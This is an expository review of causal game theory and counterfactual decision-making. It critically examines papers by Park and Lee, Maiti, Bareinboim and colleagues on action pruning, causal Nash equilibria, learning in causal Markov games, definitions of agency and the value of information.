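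The number of possible actions grows very quickly with the number of variables. Park and Lee therefore developed an algorithm that uses the causal diagram to remove actions that can't be uniquely best in any system with that diagram. They tested it on simulated systems with two learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and KL-UCB. The table shows total regret after 10,000 rounds, averaged over 1,000 runs. The unpruned list omits redundant actions but still includes those that the diagram shows to be no better than others.

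| | Pruned list | Unpruned list |
|---|---|---|
| **First system, Thompson sampling** | 67 | 171 |
| **First system, KL-UCB** | 148 | 380 |
| **Second system, Thompson sampling** | 387 | 674 |
| **Second system, KL-UCB** | 831 | 1,185 |

(Park and Lee give the figures for the pruned list as percentages of those for the unpruned list, from which the last column follows.)

These figures measure the benefit of pruning, since both lists contain counterfactual actions. A third system, run for 100,000 rounds, shows when such actions are worth including. When the best action was counterfactual, a learner limited to ordinary actions kept losing the same amount per round. When the best action was ordinary, that learner did better than the others because it had fewer actions to try, but a learner doesn't know in advance which case it faces.

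The exact numbers may not be final, because Park and Lee's *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* revises this work. It corrects some graphical statements, algorithms and proofs, and adds new or recomputed experiments.

This framework extends the set of actions differently from causal games. Its actions send fixed values to parts of a system, whereas the gambler's best policy depends on a natural value that varies from round to round. When a diagram has only an action and an outcome that share a hidden factor, Park and Lee list just two options, leaving the action alone and fixing it. Their list doesn't include playing the other machine, and the two options it does include win 15 and 30 per cent of the time in the casino.

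### What would show that people's intentions are informative?

All of these tests use simulated agents whose instincts the researchers specified, so they don't show whether real people's intentions contain useful information. Bareinboim and colleagues argue that the casino is not contrived, because cognitive scientists have found that much human decision-making is subconscious. This finding makes it plausible that people don't know why they lean towards an option, but it doesn't show that their reasons are related to the payoffs.

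Maiti and colleagues describe an experiment on the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two travellers each claim a price from 180 to 300 for a lost item. Both receive the lower claim, but the traveller who claimed less also gets a small bonus, and the one who claimed more loses a small penalty. Game theory predicts claims of 180, because each traveller gains by slightly undercutting the other. The researchers classified a claim of 300 as a spontaneous emotional response, 295 to 299 as strategic reasoning, and 181 to 294 as random. People who made spontaneous or random claims answered fastest.

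This suggests that response times can help identify instinctive choices without an interruption. But the experimenters didn't record people's first impulses and then randomise their claims, so the result doesn't show whether an impulse to claim 300 helps predict the other traveller's claim.

A useful study would have to show that the best action differs between people with different intentions. Showing that people's intentions predict their outcomes wouldn't be enough either. In the clinic with two treatments, the physician's intention predicts recovery because the physician intends treatment 0 only for patients who are too old to recover on either treatment. But treatment 0 is never worse than the other treatment for any patient, so knowing the intention doesn't improve the choice of treatment.

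Such a study is feasible if the effects are large. Researchers would need about 33 plays for each combination of intention and action, or about 130 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the casino's gap between 15 and 45 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. A gap between 35 and 45 per cent would require about 370 plays per combination, or 1,500 in total. If only one person in ten had the rarer intention, detecting this smaller gap would require recruiting about 7,500 people.

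### What makes something an agent?

In causal game theory, an agent can either let its natural mechanism produce its action or override that mechanism. Maiti and colleagues say that, by modeling this choice, structural causal models (SCMs) provide "a concrete notion of agency".

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a different causal account, defining agents, roughly, as systems that would choose a different policy if their actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

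Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it intended to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the other way in the remaining cases. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and going left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter can test whether the mouse is an agent as follows:

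1. Move the cheese so that it is on the left 90 per cent of the time, and repeat the game until the mouse has had time to learn. Going left is now better, so an agent that wants cheese will change its choice.
2. Make the mouse's position independent of its choice, and move the cheese again. If the mouse had been responding to the consequences of its choice, it will no longer respond.
3. Make the cheese independent of the mouse's position, and change how slippery the ice is. If the mouse stops responding to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

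Kenton and colleagues turn this kind of test into an algorithm that identifies which variables in a system are decisions and what those decisions are meant to achieve. They prove that it gives the right answer under several assumptions, including that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can make agents aware of each change.

A single change can be uninformative. If the cheese were on the right 60 per cent of the time instead of 90, going right would still be better (0.55 against 0.45), and the mouse would have no reason to change its choice.

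The answer can also depend on whether we count the process that created a system as part of the system. An existing thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the process of training an AI system by reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy that results.

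The two accounts often conflict when applied to the same system. To compare them, suppose the casino changes its payouts so that the intended machine becomes the better one.

| | Has an instinct to follow or override | Would adapt to the new payouts |
|---|---|---|
| **Gambler who always follows instinct** | Yes | No |
| **Gambler who always goes against instinct, out of habit** | Yes | No |
| **Learner that fixed its policy after a trial** | Yes | No |
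| **Learner that keeps updating its estimates** | Yes | Yes |

A gambler who goes against instinct out of habit is carrying out a counterfactual policy, but isn't an agent in Kenton and colleagues' sense. A program that does nothing until it has calculated the best move would adapt to new payouts and so could pass their test, yet it might have no instinct that a counterfactual policy could use.

Instincts can come from an adaptive process. A police officer in a sudden confrontation may have no time to adapt. But the training and the officer together form an agent if the instructors would have taught different reactions had the consequences of shooting been different, even though the trained instinct is fixed. This is one reason an instinct might be worth following. It also suggests distrusting an instinct when the situation has changed since the training.

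A payoff matrix leaves out default actions, so it lacks the information that either account requires. It also assumes that each player responds to payoffs, so it can't show whether something is a player. A Bayesian game with instincts as types doesn't specify how a player notices an instinct in time, or whether noticing the instinct changes it. An analyst could model the thermostat in either format as a player that prefers a room at 20 degrees, and would have to rewire the heater to show that the thermostat doesn't choose its actions for their effects.

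## How can players learn payoffs when rivals' instincts are hidden?

A player's reward can depend on both players' moves and on the hidden factors behind the rival's instinct. The player usually sees the rival's move but not the instinct. In the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a suspect who betrays a silent accomplice can't tell whether the accomplice's instinct was to stay silent.

A player doesn't need to see a rival's instincts if the rival's rule never changes, because the player can average the rewards for each combination of their own instinct and move. But if the rival switches rules, those averages change. To find an equilibrium, a player needs to know what each of the rival's possible rules would yield for both players.

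### Separating the rewards

Maiti and colleagues propose an algorithm for two players, Ctf-Nash-Learning, which works as follows:

1. Both players use counterfactual randomisation, noting their own instinct and then making a random move. Player 1 records their own instinct, both moves and both rewards.
2. Player 1 groups the rounds by these instincts and moves. Any remaining variation in the rewards within a group comes from the rival's instinct, so player 1 separates the rewards into one component for each possible instinct. Each component has a weight (how often it occurs) and an average reward.
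3. Player 1 matches components across groups by weight, treating the most common component in every group as the same rival instinct.
4. Player 1 calculates the payoffs for every pair of rules and solves the resulting game.

If f is player 1's rule and g is the rival's, the payoffs in step 4 are

$$\sum_{x_1'} P(x_1') \sum_i p_i(x_1')\, R_i\big(x_1', f(x_1'), g(i)\big),$$

where i labels the rival's instincts, $p_i$ is the weight of instinct i and $R_i$ is the average reward for that combination of instincts and moves.

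Maiti and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100,000 rounds of scenario M2, in which both suspects misread their circumstances. In about 30,000 of them, player 1 had an instinct to cooperate but defected. The rewards in those rounds, with player 1's first, were as follows.

| Rival's move | More common reward | Less common reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | 0, −14 (about 9,000 rounds) | 0, 0 (about 6,000) |
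| **Defects** | 0, 0 (about 9,000 rounds) | 0, −8 (about 6,000) |

The weights are 0.6 and 0.4 in both rows, so player 1 can match the components. With the more common instinct, the rival gets −14 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. With the less common one, the rival gets 0 by cooperating and −8 by defecting. To maximise their payoff, the rival should therefore defect in the first case and cooperate in the second. Matching the components the other way round would have made it look as if the rival should always defect.

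Every entry in the estimated 4×4 payoff matrix was within 0.05 of the exact value. In the estimated matrix's equilibrium, both suspects again did the opposite of their instincts.

The matching step requires the rival's instincts to have different frequencies. Maiti and colleagues state this assumption, but another of their examples violates it, because each player's instinct is a fair coin toss. In that example, when player 1 goes against instinct, they get 2 if the rival's move matches the rival's instinct and −4 if it doesn't. Player 1 sees only that they get 2 half the time and −4 half the time, whichever move the rival makes. The data would be the same if the rival's move made no difference. But player 1 would then average −1 against any rival, whereas they actually get 2 every time against a rival who follows instinct.

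Correlated instincts cause a further problem. In the earlier example, two people each show heads or tails, and their instincts agree 80 per cent of the time because they saw the same advertisement. The rewards depend only on the two moves, so there are no components to separate. The algorithm then treats the rival's two instincts as equally likely, whatever player 1's instinct is. In the learned game, following instinct therefore looks the same as tossing a coin, which makes it an equilibrium strategy for player 1. In the real game, a rival who does the opposite of their own instinct would beat this strategy 80 per cent of the time. This example satisfies the assumptions that Maiti and colleagues list, so their guarantee needs a stronger condition, such as independent instincts.

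*Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a related test, which checks whether firms' choices are independent once researchers account for everything they can observe. If the choices are still correlated, the markets may differ in some hidden way. Similarly, players could act on instinct for a while and check whether their moves are correlated.

### What the player can't learn about the rival

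Player 1 learns that the rival has one instinct with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, but not which is the instinct to cooperate. The instinct to cooperate has probability 0.6 in M2 and 0.4 in M1, where suspects read their circumstances correctly. The random moves don't let player 1 tell the two kinds of rival apart.

A wrong guess swaps the columns for "follows instinct" and "does the opposite" in the payoff matrix. The columns for fixed moves stay where they are, because a rival who always defects does so whatever the instincts are called. If the rival can use every rule, the swap doesn't affect player 1's equilibrium strategy, because the same columns are available under different names. With three moves, each of the six ways to label the rival's instincts rearranges the same 27 columns.

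The labels do matter if the rival can only follow instinct. Against an instinctive rival who misreads circumstances, always defecting yields 0, and cooperating exactly when one's own circumstances are good yields −0.24. If the rival reads circumstances correctly, the same policies yield −2.40 and 0. For a player who can't tell which rival they face, always defecting is therefore the better of the two policies only if they are at least 91 per cent sure that the rival misreads circumstances.

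The theorem by Maiti and colleagues covers games in which the rival chooses, before play, to keep either the fixed moves alone or all the counterfactual rules. The algorithm leaves out the other two options, which are to keep only instinct or to keep instinct together with the fixed moves.

Player 1 could tell M1 from M2 by watching the rival act on instinct. Over 100 such rounds, the rival would cooperate about 40 times in M1 and about 60 times in M2.

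### If instincts become visible afterwards

The problem is easier if players find out each other's instincts after every step. Maiti and Bareinboim make this assumption in their first algorithm for Markov games, CNash-VI-FO. Players still see only their own instinct when they choose a move.

The algorithm estimates the rewards and the probabilities of the next state for every combination of state, instincts and moves. It also calculates an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each combination, which are further apart for combinations it has rarely tried. Before each episode, it uses these values to solve the Bayesian games in which instincts are types. The players then use the resulting policies, and the new data improve the estimates. At the end, it returns the policies for which the optimistic and pessimistic values were closest.

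Maiti and Bareinboim prove that, with high probability, no player can gain more than ε by deviating from these policies if the number of episodes is at least of order

$$\frac{H^4 S^2 \left(\prod_i A_i\right)^3}{\varepsilon^2},$$

ignoring a logarithmic factor. H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states and $\prod_i A_i$ is the product of the players' numbers of moves. Halving ε quadruples the bound, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 16. (One line of the printed proof has H³ where the line before it implies H⁴. Maiti and Bareinboim restore the missing factor with a separate argument, so the final bound is unaffected.)

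The bound for an ordinary Markov game contains $\prod_i A_i$ rather than $(\prod_i A_i)^3$. The extra factor of $(\prod_i A_i)^2$ comes from treating the instincts as part of the state. There are as many combinations of instincts as of moves, so S states become $S\prod_i A_i$, and the bound grows with the square of the number of states. For two players, the extra factor is 16 with two moves each and 81 with three. Maiti and Bareinboim suggest that a more careful version of the algorithm could remove one factor of $\prod_i A_i$ by estimating the frequency of each instinct separately from the state transitions.

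*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) makes a similar assumption for a single learner, who acts without seeing the true state but finds it out later. The assumption is reasonable when a designer trains all the agents in a simulation and can record everything. Competitors have less reason to reveal their instincts truthfully, since a rival could use the information against them. Maiti and Bareinboim note that without such disclosure, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially in the worst case.

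### If instincts stay hidden

Maiti and Bareinboim also give an algorithm, CNash-VI-NO, for two players who never see each other's instincts. As in the one-shot game, both players move at random for many episodes, separate the rewards into components and solve the estimated game. They also have to separate the next-state probabilities, which may depend on the rival's instinct too.

The algorithm requires the reward distributions for the rival's different instincts to be linearly independent, meaning no distribution is a weighted sum of the others. The next-state probabilities must also be linearly independent, unless the rival's instinct doesn't affect them. They can be linearly independent only if the game has at least as many states as the rival has moves. If rewards contain no randomness beyond the instincts, the reward condition means roughly that each rival instinct must produce a different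 reward.

If rewards are random, linearly independent reward distributions are not enough for a player to learn the payoffs. Suppose a player wins half the time in one group of rounds, and already knows that the rival's instincts A and B have weights 0.6 and 0.4. The player might win 70 per cent of the time against instinct A and 20 per cent against B, since 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5. But the win rates could also be 30 and 80 per cent. The two distributions are linearly independent in both cases, and more rounds would not help the player tell the cases apart, because the player wins half the time in each.

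For this step, both Columbia reports cite a theorem by Sidney Yakowitz and John Spragins, which Yakowitz (1969) restates in *A Consistent Estimator for the Identification of Finite Mixtures*. The theorem requires the whole family of possible component distributions to be linearly independent, which is stronger than requiring this only of the actual components. Normal distributions meet this condition, so a player could separate two bell curves, but binomial distributions, which include wins and losses, do not. The same problem affects the next state, because a distribution over a few states is much like one over wins and losses.

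More observations per round would help. In *Generalized Identifiability Bounds for Mixture Models with Grouped Samples*, Vandermeulen and Saitenmacher (2022) consider learners who receive observations in groups, each known to come from a single mixture component. If the components are linearly independent, three observations per group are enough to identify them. The observations can also be of different kinds. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) builds on Joseph Kruskal's theorem about three variables that are independent of one another within each hidden class. Under suitable conditions, their joint distribution determines the classes, except for the labels.

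In a Markov game, these three variables could be player 1's reward, player 2's reward and the next state. They would have to be independent of one another given the current state and both players' instincts and moves. The players would then need to analyse all three together, whereas CNash-VI-NO separates rewards and next states independently.

Maiti and Bareinboim prove that, as the number of random episodes grows without limit, the most that either player could gain by deviating from the learned policies shrinks to zero. The proof assumes that the players have a method of separating mixtures that converges to the truth. No such method exists when each round gives only a single win-or-lose reward. Even when one does exist, the theorem does not give the number of episodes needed to guarantee a given accuracy.

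Both players must also choose their moves at random throughout the learning phase. If the rival followed instinct instead, player 1 would never see what happens when the rival goes against it. Maiti and Bareinboim leave uncooperative rivals to future work.

### Testing the algorithm on the repeated dilemma

Maiti and Bareinboim tested the CNash-VI-NO algorithm on the repeated Causal Prisoner's Dilemma. The algorithm learned a policy from 100,000 rounds of random moves. That policy then beat tit-for-tat and always defecting in 10,000-round matches, and its total payoff stayed near zero in both matches.

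The test used scenario M1, in which the best policy is to follow instinct. The algorithm had to learn this from data, but a suspect who always followed instinct would have done just as well. The opponents' rules were also fixed, so player 1 could have found the same policy by averaging rewards for each combination of their own instinct and move. Neither match therefore tests whether separating the rival's instincts helps, although the 4×4 matrix from the one-shot experiment shows that they can be separated.

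The totals leave out what the suspects lose while learning. Suspects who move at random average −2.60 per round, compared with −1.92 from mutual defection. Over 100,000 rounds, each suspect loses about 67,500 more than under mutual defection. Even if both then got 0 in every round, they would need about 35,000 rounds to make up the difference.

A much shorter learning phase would have been enough here, because both players' moves and circumstances fully determine each reward in the dilemma. With 2,000 random rounds, player 1 would correctly identify the more common component in all eight groups about 99 per cent of the time. Noisy rewards would require more data.

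### Learning in the wind

These algorithms' tables grow too large in complex environments, so Maiti and Bareinboim also trained neural networks on two simulated tasks. In the cooperative task, three agents try to cover three targets without colliding. In the other, two agents try to reach a secret goal while keeping an adversary away from it. Gusts of wind push the targets and blank out the agents' sensors for six steps at a time.

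Both the causal and the baseline agents used MADDPG, a standard method in which each agent's network learns with help from a "critic", a second network that sees more information during training. During gusts, the causal agents also received an instinct, which was a recommended move towards the nearest target or the secret goal. The simulator calculated this move from the true positions, which the agents' own sensors could not detect at the time. The baseline agents and the adversary received no instinct.

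After training, Maiti and Bareinboim evaluated each version on the same 300 episodes of each task, with identical wind. In the cooperative task, the average reward per agent rose from −31.93 to −24.00. In the task with an adversary, the two cooperating agents' average rose from 5.86 to 26.88. The gains varied with the number of gusts in an episode.

| Gusts in the episode | Gain in the cooperative task | Gain in the task with an adversary |
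|---|---|---|
| **None** | 7.06 | 3.09 |
| **One** | 7.74 | 5.02 |
| **Two** | 7.76 | 11.02 |
| **Three or more** | 8.49 | 29.39 |

The extra input is blank when there is no wind, so it can't directly explain the gain of 7.06 in calm episodes of the cooperative task. The causal agents may have learned better policies because they and their critics had more information during training. Each version was trained only once, so the gain may also come from a lucky training run. The reported statistical significance accounts for variation between evaluation episodes, but not between training runs.

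In the task with an adversary, the gain grows so steeply with the wind that the extra input probably causes most of it. But that input let the causal agents locate the goal when the other agents couldn't, which would help any agent. A baseline that received the same recommended move would be identical to the causal agent. The experiment therefore measures the value of this information and doesn't show that agents develop useful instincts of their own.

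The simulation also departs from the theory's assumption that hidden factors are independent across steps and players, because each gust lasts six steps and affects every agent.

Maiti and Bareinboim mention an earlier experiment with a different learning method, MAPPO, in which agents with the extra input did worse than agents without it after enough training. The agents with the extra input became predictable, and the adversary learned to exploit them. Maiti and Bareinboim suggest that MADDPG avoided this partly because it keeps learning from old data, which slows the adversary's adaptation.

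## Does having more kinds of action make a player better off?

Gaining access to counterfactual policies can't make a lone player worse off, because the player can always ignore them, but it can hurt a player with rivals, who may behave differently once they know about the new options.

The lone player's guarantee still holds if the rivals' strategies stay fixed, since Maiti and Bareinboim prove in *Sequential Causal Games* that the best counterfactual policy is at least as good a response to any such strategies as the best interventional one. But rivals may play differently in an equilibrium with counterfactual policies than in one without them, so the theorem doesn't settle which equilibrium is better for the player. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* describes the same difficulty for information in general, since competitors may also change their behavior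 when a player investigates nature.

### An example in which extra options hurt

Maiti and colleagues construct a game in which counterfactual policies make player 1 worse off. Each player has two moves, and each player's instinct is an independent fair coin toss. The payoffs (player 1's first) depend only on whether each player's move matches their own instinct.

| | Player 2 matches own instinct | Player 2 goes against own instinct |
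|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 matches own instinct** | −2, 2 | −2, −6 |
| **Player 1 goes against own instinct** | 2, −2 | −4, 0 |

(In the SCM, the payoffs depend on whether the moves match two hidden factors, which in this game always equal the instincts.)

A fixed move matches the player's instinct half the time, so its payoffs are averages of the entries above. In Maiti and colleagues' version, player 1 can use any counterfactual rule, while player 2 can only follow instinct or make a fixed move. Each player's two fixed moves have the same payoffs, so the table below shows them once.

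| | Player 2 follows instinct | Player 2 makes a fixed move |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 follows instinct** | −2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| **Player 1 makes a fixed move** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Player 1 does the opposite** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

The ordinary payoff matrix has −1.5 for both players in all four cells, so it suggests that their choices make no difference.

Suppose first that player 1 can't do the opposite of instinct. Player 2 then does better by following instinct, whatever player 1 does. Player 1's best reply is a fixed move, and both get 0.

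Now suppose player 1 can do the opposite. This is player 1's best reply to either of player 2's actions, yielding 2 instead of 0 or −1 instead of −1.5, so player 2 expects it. Following instinct would now give player 2 −2, while a fixed move gives −1. Player 2 therefore makes a fixed move, and both get −1. (Maiti and colleagues give −1.5 in one later sentence, but their matrix gives −1.)

If player 2 had kept following instinct, the new option would have raised player 1's payoff from 0 to 2. Player 2's response lowers it from 2 to −1. A mere promise not to use the option wouldn't help player 1, because player 2 knows that player 1 would do better by breaking it.

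Player 1 is still harmed if player 2 can also do the opposite. Both players must then randomise in equilibrium. Player 1 goes against instinct 80 per cent of the time and gets −2, while player 2 matches instinct a third of the time and gets −1.2. Without counterfactual policies, player 1 would still get 0 against this more capable rival.

### Choosing which kinds of action to keep

Maiti and colleagues let players give up some of their options before the game starts. In a layer selection game, each player chooses one of four sets of actions to keep: instinct alone, fixed moves alone, both, or all counterfactual rules. The payoffs for each combination of choices come from a Nash equilibrium of the game that remains. The layer selection game for the example above is:

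| | Player 2 keeps instinct | Player 2 keeps fixed moves | Player 2 keeps both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 keeps instinct** | −2, 2 | −2, −2 | −2, 2 |
| **Player 1 keeps fixed moves** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 keeps both** | 0, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 keeps all rules** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |

In one equilibrium, player 1 keeps only fixed moves and player 2 keeps both instinct and fixed moves, so both get 0. If player 1 kept all the rules instead, it would get −1. Player 2 also can't get more than 0 by changing its choice. Maiti and colleagues report this equilibrium as the solution, and it shows that a player can benefit from giving up counterfactual policies.

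Maiti and colleagues don't mention another equilibrium, in which player 1 keeps all the rules, player 2 keeps only fixed moves, and both get −1. Renouncing the counterfactual rules would lower player 1's payoff to −1.5, because player 2 has already given up instinct. Player 2 gains nothing by giving up instinct, since keeping both kinds of action is never worse and is sometimes better. We could exclude this equilibrium for that reason, but Maiti and colleagues' definition allows it.

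They define a causal Nash equilibrium (CNE) in three steps:

1. Find a Nash equilibrium of the layer selection game, possibly one in which players randomise over which actions to keep.
2. For each player, combine all the sets of actions that the player keeps with positive probability.
3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player has this combined set.

In scenario M2 of the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, the layer selection game has only one equilibrium. Both suspects keep all the rules, do the opposite of their instincts and get 0, so neither has a reason to give any of them up.

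In *Learning in Causal Markov Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim define a "causal Nash equilibrium" as a Nash equilibrium in counterfactual policies, with no layer selection. When both players in the harmful example have all the rules available, player 1 gets −2 under this newer definition, but can get 0 under the older one by first renouncing some of the rules.

### What the theorems guarantee

Maiti and colleagues prove that every causal normal-form game has a CNE. The layer selection game has finitely many choices, so it has a Nash equilibrium, and so does the game that remains after the players have chosen their layers.

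To write down the layer selection game, we have to pick one equilibrium for each game that could remain. This choice can determine whether renouncing an option seems to help. In the ordinary Battle of the Sexes, player 1 would rather meet at the ballet than at the football. Suppose the players' instincts are uninformative coin tosses. Then meeting at either event is an equilibrium, with or without counterfactual rules. If we pick the ballet when player 1 keeps only fixed moves and the football when player 1 keeps all the rules, player 1 appears to gain by renouncing rules that were worthless. If we swap the two picks, player 1 appears to lose by renouncing them.

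Maiti and colleagues acknowledge that one causal game can have several layer selection games and several CNEs. Their harmful example has only one layer selection game, because each of the games that could remain has only one equilibrium payoff for each player.

They also state a theorem about the "dominance of causal strategies". Suppose the layer selection game has an equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and write $A_i^*$ for the set of actions that player i keeps. Then, for any other set $A_i$,

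$$\text{NE}_i(A_i^*, A_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; \text{NE}_i(A_i, A_{-i}^*),$$

where $\text{NE}_i$ is player i's payoff in the equilibrium picked for the remaining game, and $A_{-i}^*$ is what the other players keep. The inequality holds because $(A_i^*, A_{-i}^*)$ is an equilibrium of the layer selection game. The right-hand side is what player i would get by keeping $A_i$ instead, and in an equilibrium no such change is profitable. The theorem therefore restates the definition of an equilibrium without randomisation.

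It doesn't compare a CNE with an equilibrium of the ordinary game. A simple example shows that counterfactually rational strategies can leave everyone worse off, contrary to the stronger claim in the abstract of *A Causal Approach to Game Theory* that they dominate those of standard game theory.

Suppose two crews fish from a shared stock. Each crew has two fishing grounds to choose from, and unseen currents always draw it to the poorer one. Each ground is equally likely to be the poorer one, independently for each crew. Compared with an average day, a crew gains 1 at its richer ground and loses 1 at its poorer one. A good catch also depletes the stock, which lowers the other crew's payoff by 2, while a bad catch raises the other crew's payoff by 2.

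| | Payoff to each crew if both do this |
|---|---|
| **Follow instinct** | +1 |
| **Make a fixed choice of ground** | 0 |
| **Do the opposite of instinct** | −1 |

Whatever the other crew does, a crew gains 1 by doing the opposite of its instinct and 0 on average by making a fixed choice. Keeping all the rules is therefore the best choice in the layer selection game, and the only CNE gives both crews −1. They would each get 0 if neither could consult its instinct. Letting players renounce options doesn't help, because the layer selection game is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each crew wants the other to renounce options but does better by keeping its own.

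The condition that nobody randomises also matters. In the layer selection game above, suppose player 1 keeps all the rules, while player 2 keeps only fixed moves with probability 0.8 and otherwise keeps both instinct and fixed moves. This is an equilibrium. Player 1 gets −1 and would get −1.2 by giving up the counterfactual rules, while player 2 gets −1 from either choice. But when we combine player 2's sets in the second step of the definition, player 2 has both instinct and fixed moves for certain. Player 1 could now get 0 instead of −1 by giving up the counterfactual rules, so this CNE leaves player 1 with the options that do harm. In *Sequential Causal Games*, Maiti and Bareinboim write that no player in a CNE can gain by switching to a kind of action that the layer selection game excluded. This is true if nobody randomises, but not in general.

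### Making a renunciation credible

Player 1 benefits from renouncing counterfactual policies only if player 2 keeps following instinct. But if player 2 does so, player 1 could secretly do the opposite of instinct and get 2 instead of 0, while player 2 would get −2. The renunciation must therefore be binding, and player 2 must be able to see that it is.

Maiti and colleagues assume that all players know that the others can give up part of their action space. They suggest that a player can renounce counterfactual policies by refusing to observe their instinct. That would work if the player really didn't observe it, but a rival usually can't tell whether they did. Player 1 could solve this problem by giving a referee a sealed move before any instinct forms, while player 2 watches.

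Player 2 doesn't have to be certain that the renunciation is genuine. Suppose player 2 thinks player 1 will make a fixed move with probability c and will otherwise do the opposite of instinct. Player 2 expects −2(1 − c) from following instinct and −1.5c − (1 − c) from a fixed move, so following instinct is better whenever c is above 0.4.

Player 1 could therefore do better than complete renunciation by visibly committing to do the opposite just under 60 per cent of the time and make a fixed move otherwise. Player 2 would still follow instinct, and player 1 would get almost 1.2. The layer selection game excludes such commitments because players can only choose which kinds of action to keep.

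Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, points out that models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. He finds that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

In the harmful example, suppose player 2 sees whether player 1 has renounced the counterfactual rules but gets it wrong 1 per cent of the time. If player 1 were certain to renounce them, player 2 would treat any sign to the contrary as an error and follow instinct regardless. Player 1 would then do better by keeping the rules. So in the only equilibrium without randomisation, player 1 keeps the rules and both players get −1.

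*Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1997) shows that Bagwell's result depends on excluding randomisation. His game always has a mixed equilibrium that is close to the outcome under perfect observation when the noise is small. The harmful example has one too. In this equilibrium, with a 1 per cent error rate, player 1 renounces the rules 98.5 per cent of the time. Player 2 always follows instinct after seeing a renunciation, and does so about a third of the time otherwise. Player 1 gets about −0.01, almost as much as with perfect observation. In another mixed equilibrium, player 1 almost always keeps the rules and gets about −0.99, so the players could end up near either outcome.

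A small loss of payoff from looking can have a similar effect to noise. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the action were invisible. In the harmful example, this is true only of the equilibrium without randomisation. If looking lowers player 2's payoff by 0.01, there is also an equilibrium in which player 1 secretly keeps the rules 1 per cent of the time and player 2 looks two-thirds of the time. Player 1 then gets 0, so the commitment keeps its full value.

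Experimental evidence suggests that real commitments are less fragile than Bagwell's result implies. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment with four versions of a game similar to his, which varied in how accurately the second player learned the first player's move. It found no support for his prediction among experienced players. This supports the idea that a slightly unclear renunciation can work, although the players were committing to an ordinary move, which is easier to observe than whether someone has consulted an instinct.

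### When information hurts

An instinct works like a private type, so letting a player consult it is equivalent to giving the player information. Game theorists have long known that information can hurt the player who receives it.

*On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) studies an outsider, called a maven, who knows something relevant to a game but doesn't play in it. The paper analyses which outcomes the maven can bring about by choosing what to tell the players, and how much the maven's information is worth.

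Suppose player 1 in the harmful example can't notice their own instinct, but a psychologist can read it. If the psychologist stays silent, both players get 0. If the psychologist publicly agrees to tell player 1, both get −1, so each would give up as much as 1 to keep the psychologist silent. If the psychologist tells player 1 secretly, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets −2. So the information lowers player 1's payoff by 1 if player 2 knows that player 1 will receive it, but raises it by 2 if player 2 doesn't know.

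Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objects to the usual claim that information hurts, because that claim compares equilibria of two different games. He argues for putting both situations inside one larger game in which players are uncertain which situation they are in. He then proves that a player can't be worse off in equilibrium when only that player's information improves.

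To apply this to the harmful example, suppose that with probability λ player 1 can consult instinct, and that only player 1 knows whether they can. Player 2 must therefore behave the same way in both cases.

| | Player 2's response | Player 1 can consult instinct | Player 1 can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| **λ below 0.6** | Follows instinct | 2 | 0 |
| **λ above 0.6** | Makes a fixed move | −1 | −1.5 |

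In each row, player 1 does better when able to consult instinct. The ability therefore helps player 1, and the harm comes from player 2's belief that player 1 is likely to have it. A higher λ hurts player 1 whether or not player 1 can consult instinct. Neyman's result is compatible with Maiti and colleagues' example because the example changes what player 2 knows as well as what player 1 can do.

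The harm also occurs only in games where the players' interests are not completely opposed. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* explains that in zero-sum games, each player gains from knowing more. In a two-player zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium payoff is the highest average payoff the player can guarantee against any opponent. Extra rules can't reduce this amount. Players in matching pennies or Kuhn poker therefore have no reason to give up their own counterfactual policies, although they may want their opponents to give up theirs.

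At the other extreme, more information helps everyone if the players' interests coincide closely enough. In *Positive Value of Information in Games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2002) consider games in which, given the players' information, one combination of payoffs is best for every player. They prove that an equilibrium gives these payoffs and that no player does better in any equilibrium with less information.

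The Causal Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies the condition when both suspects can use their instincts, because both can then get 0, the highest payoff available to either. The harmful example doesn't satisfy it, because player 1's best outcome is (2, −2) and player 2's is (−2, 2).

### Do causal actions help in leader–follower games?

Thumm tested whether the extra kinds of action help when one player moves first and another sees the move before responding. He simulated 100 games, half randomly generated and half drawn from five types he designed to favour causal reasoning, such as the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In every game, the players' combined payoff was the same as in the standard leader–follower equilibrium. A further test with 240 simulated government contracts also showed no benefit.

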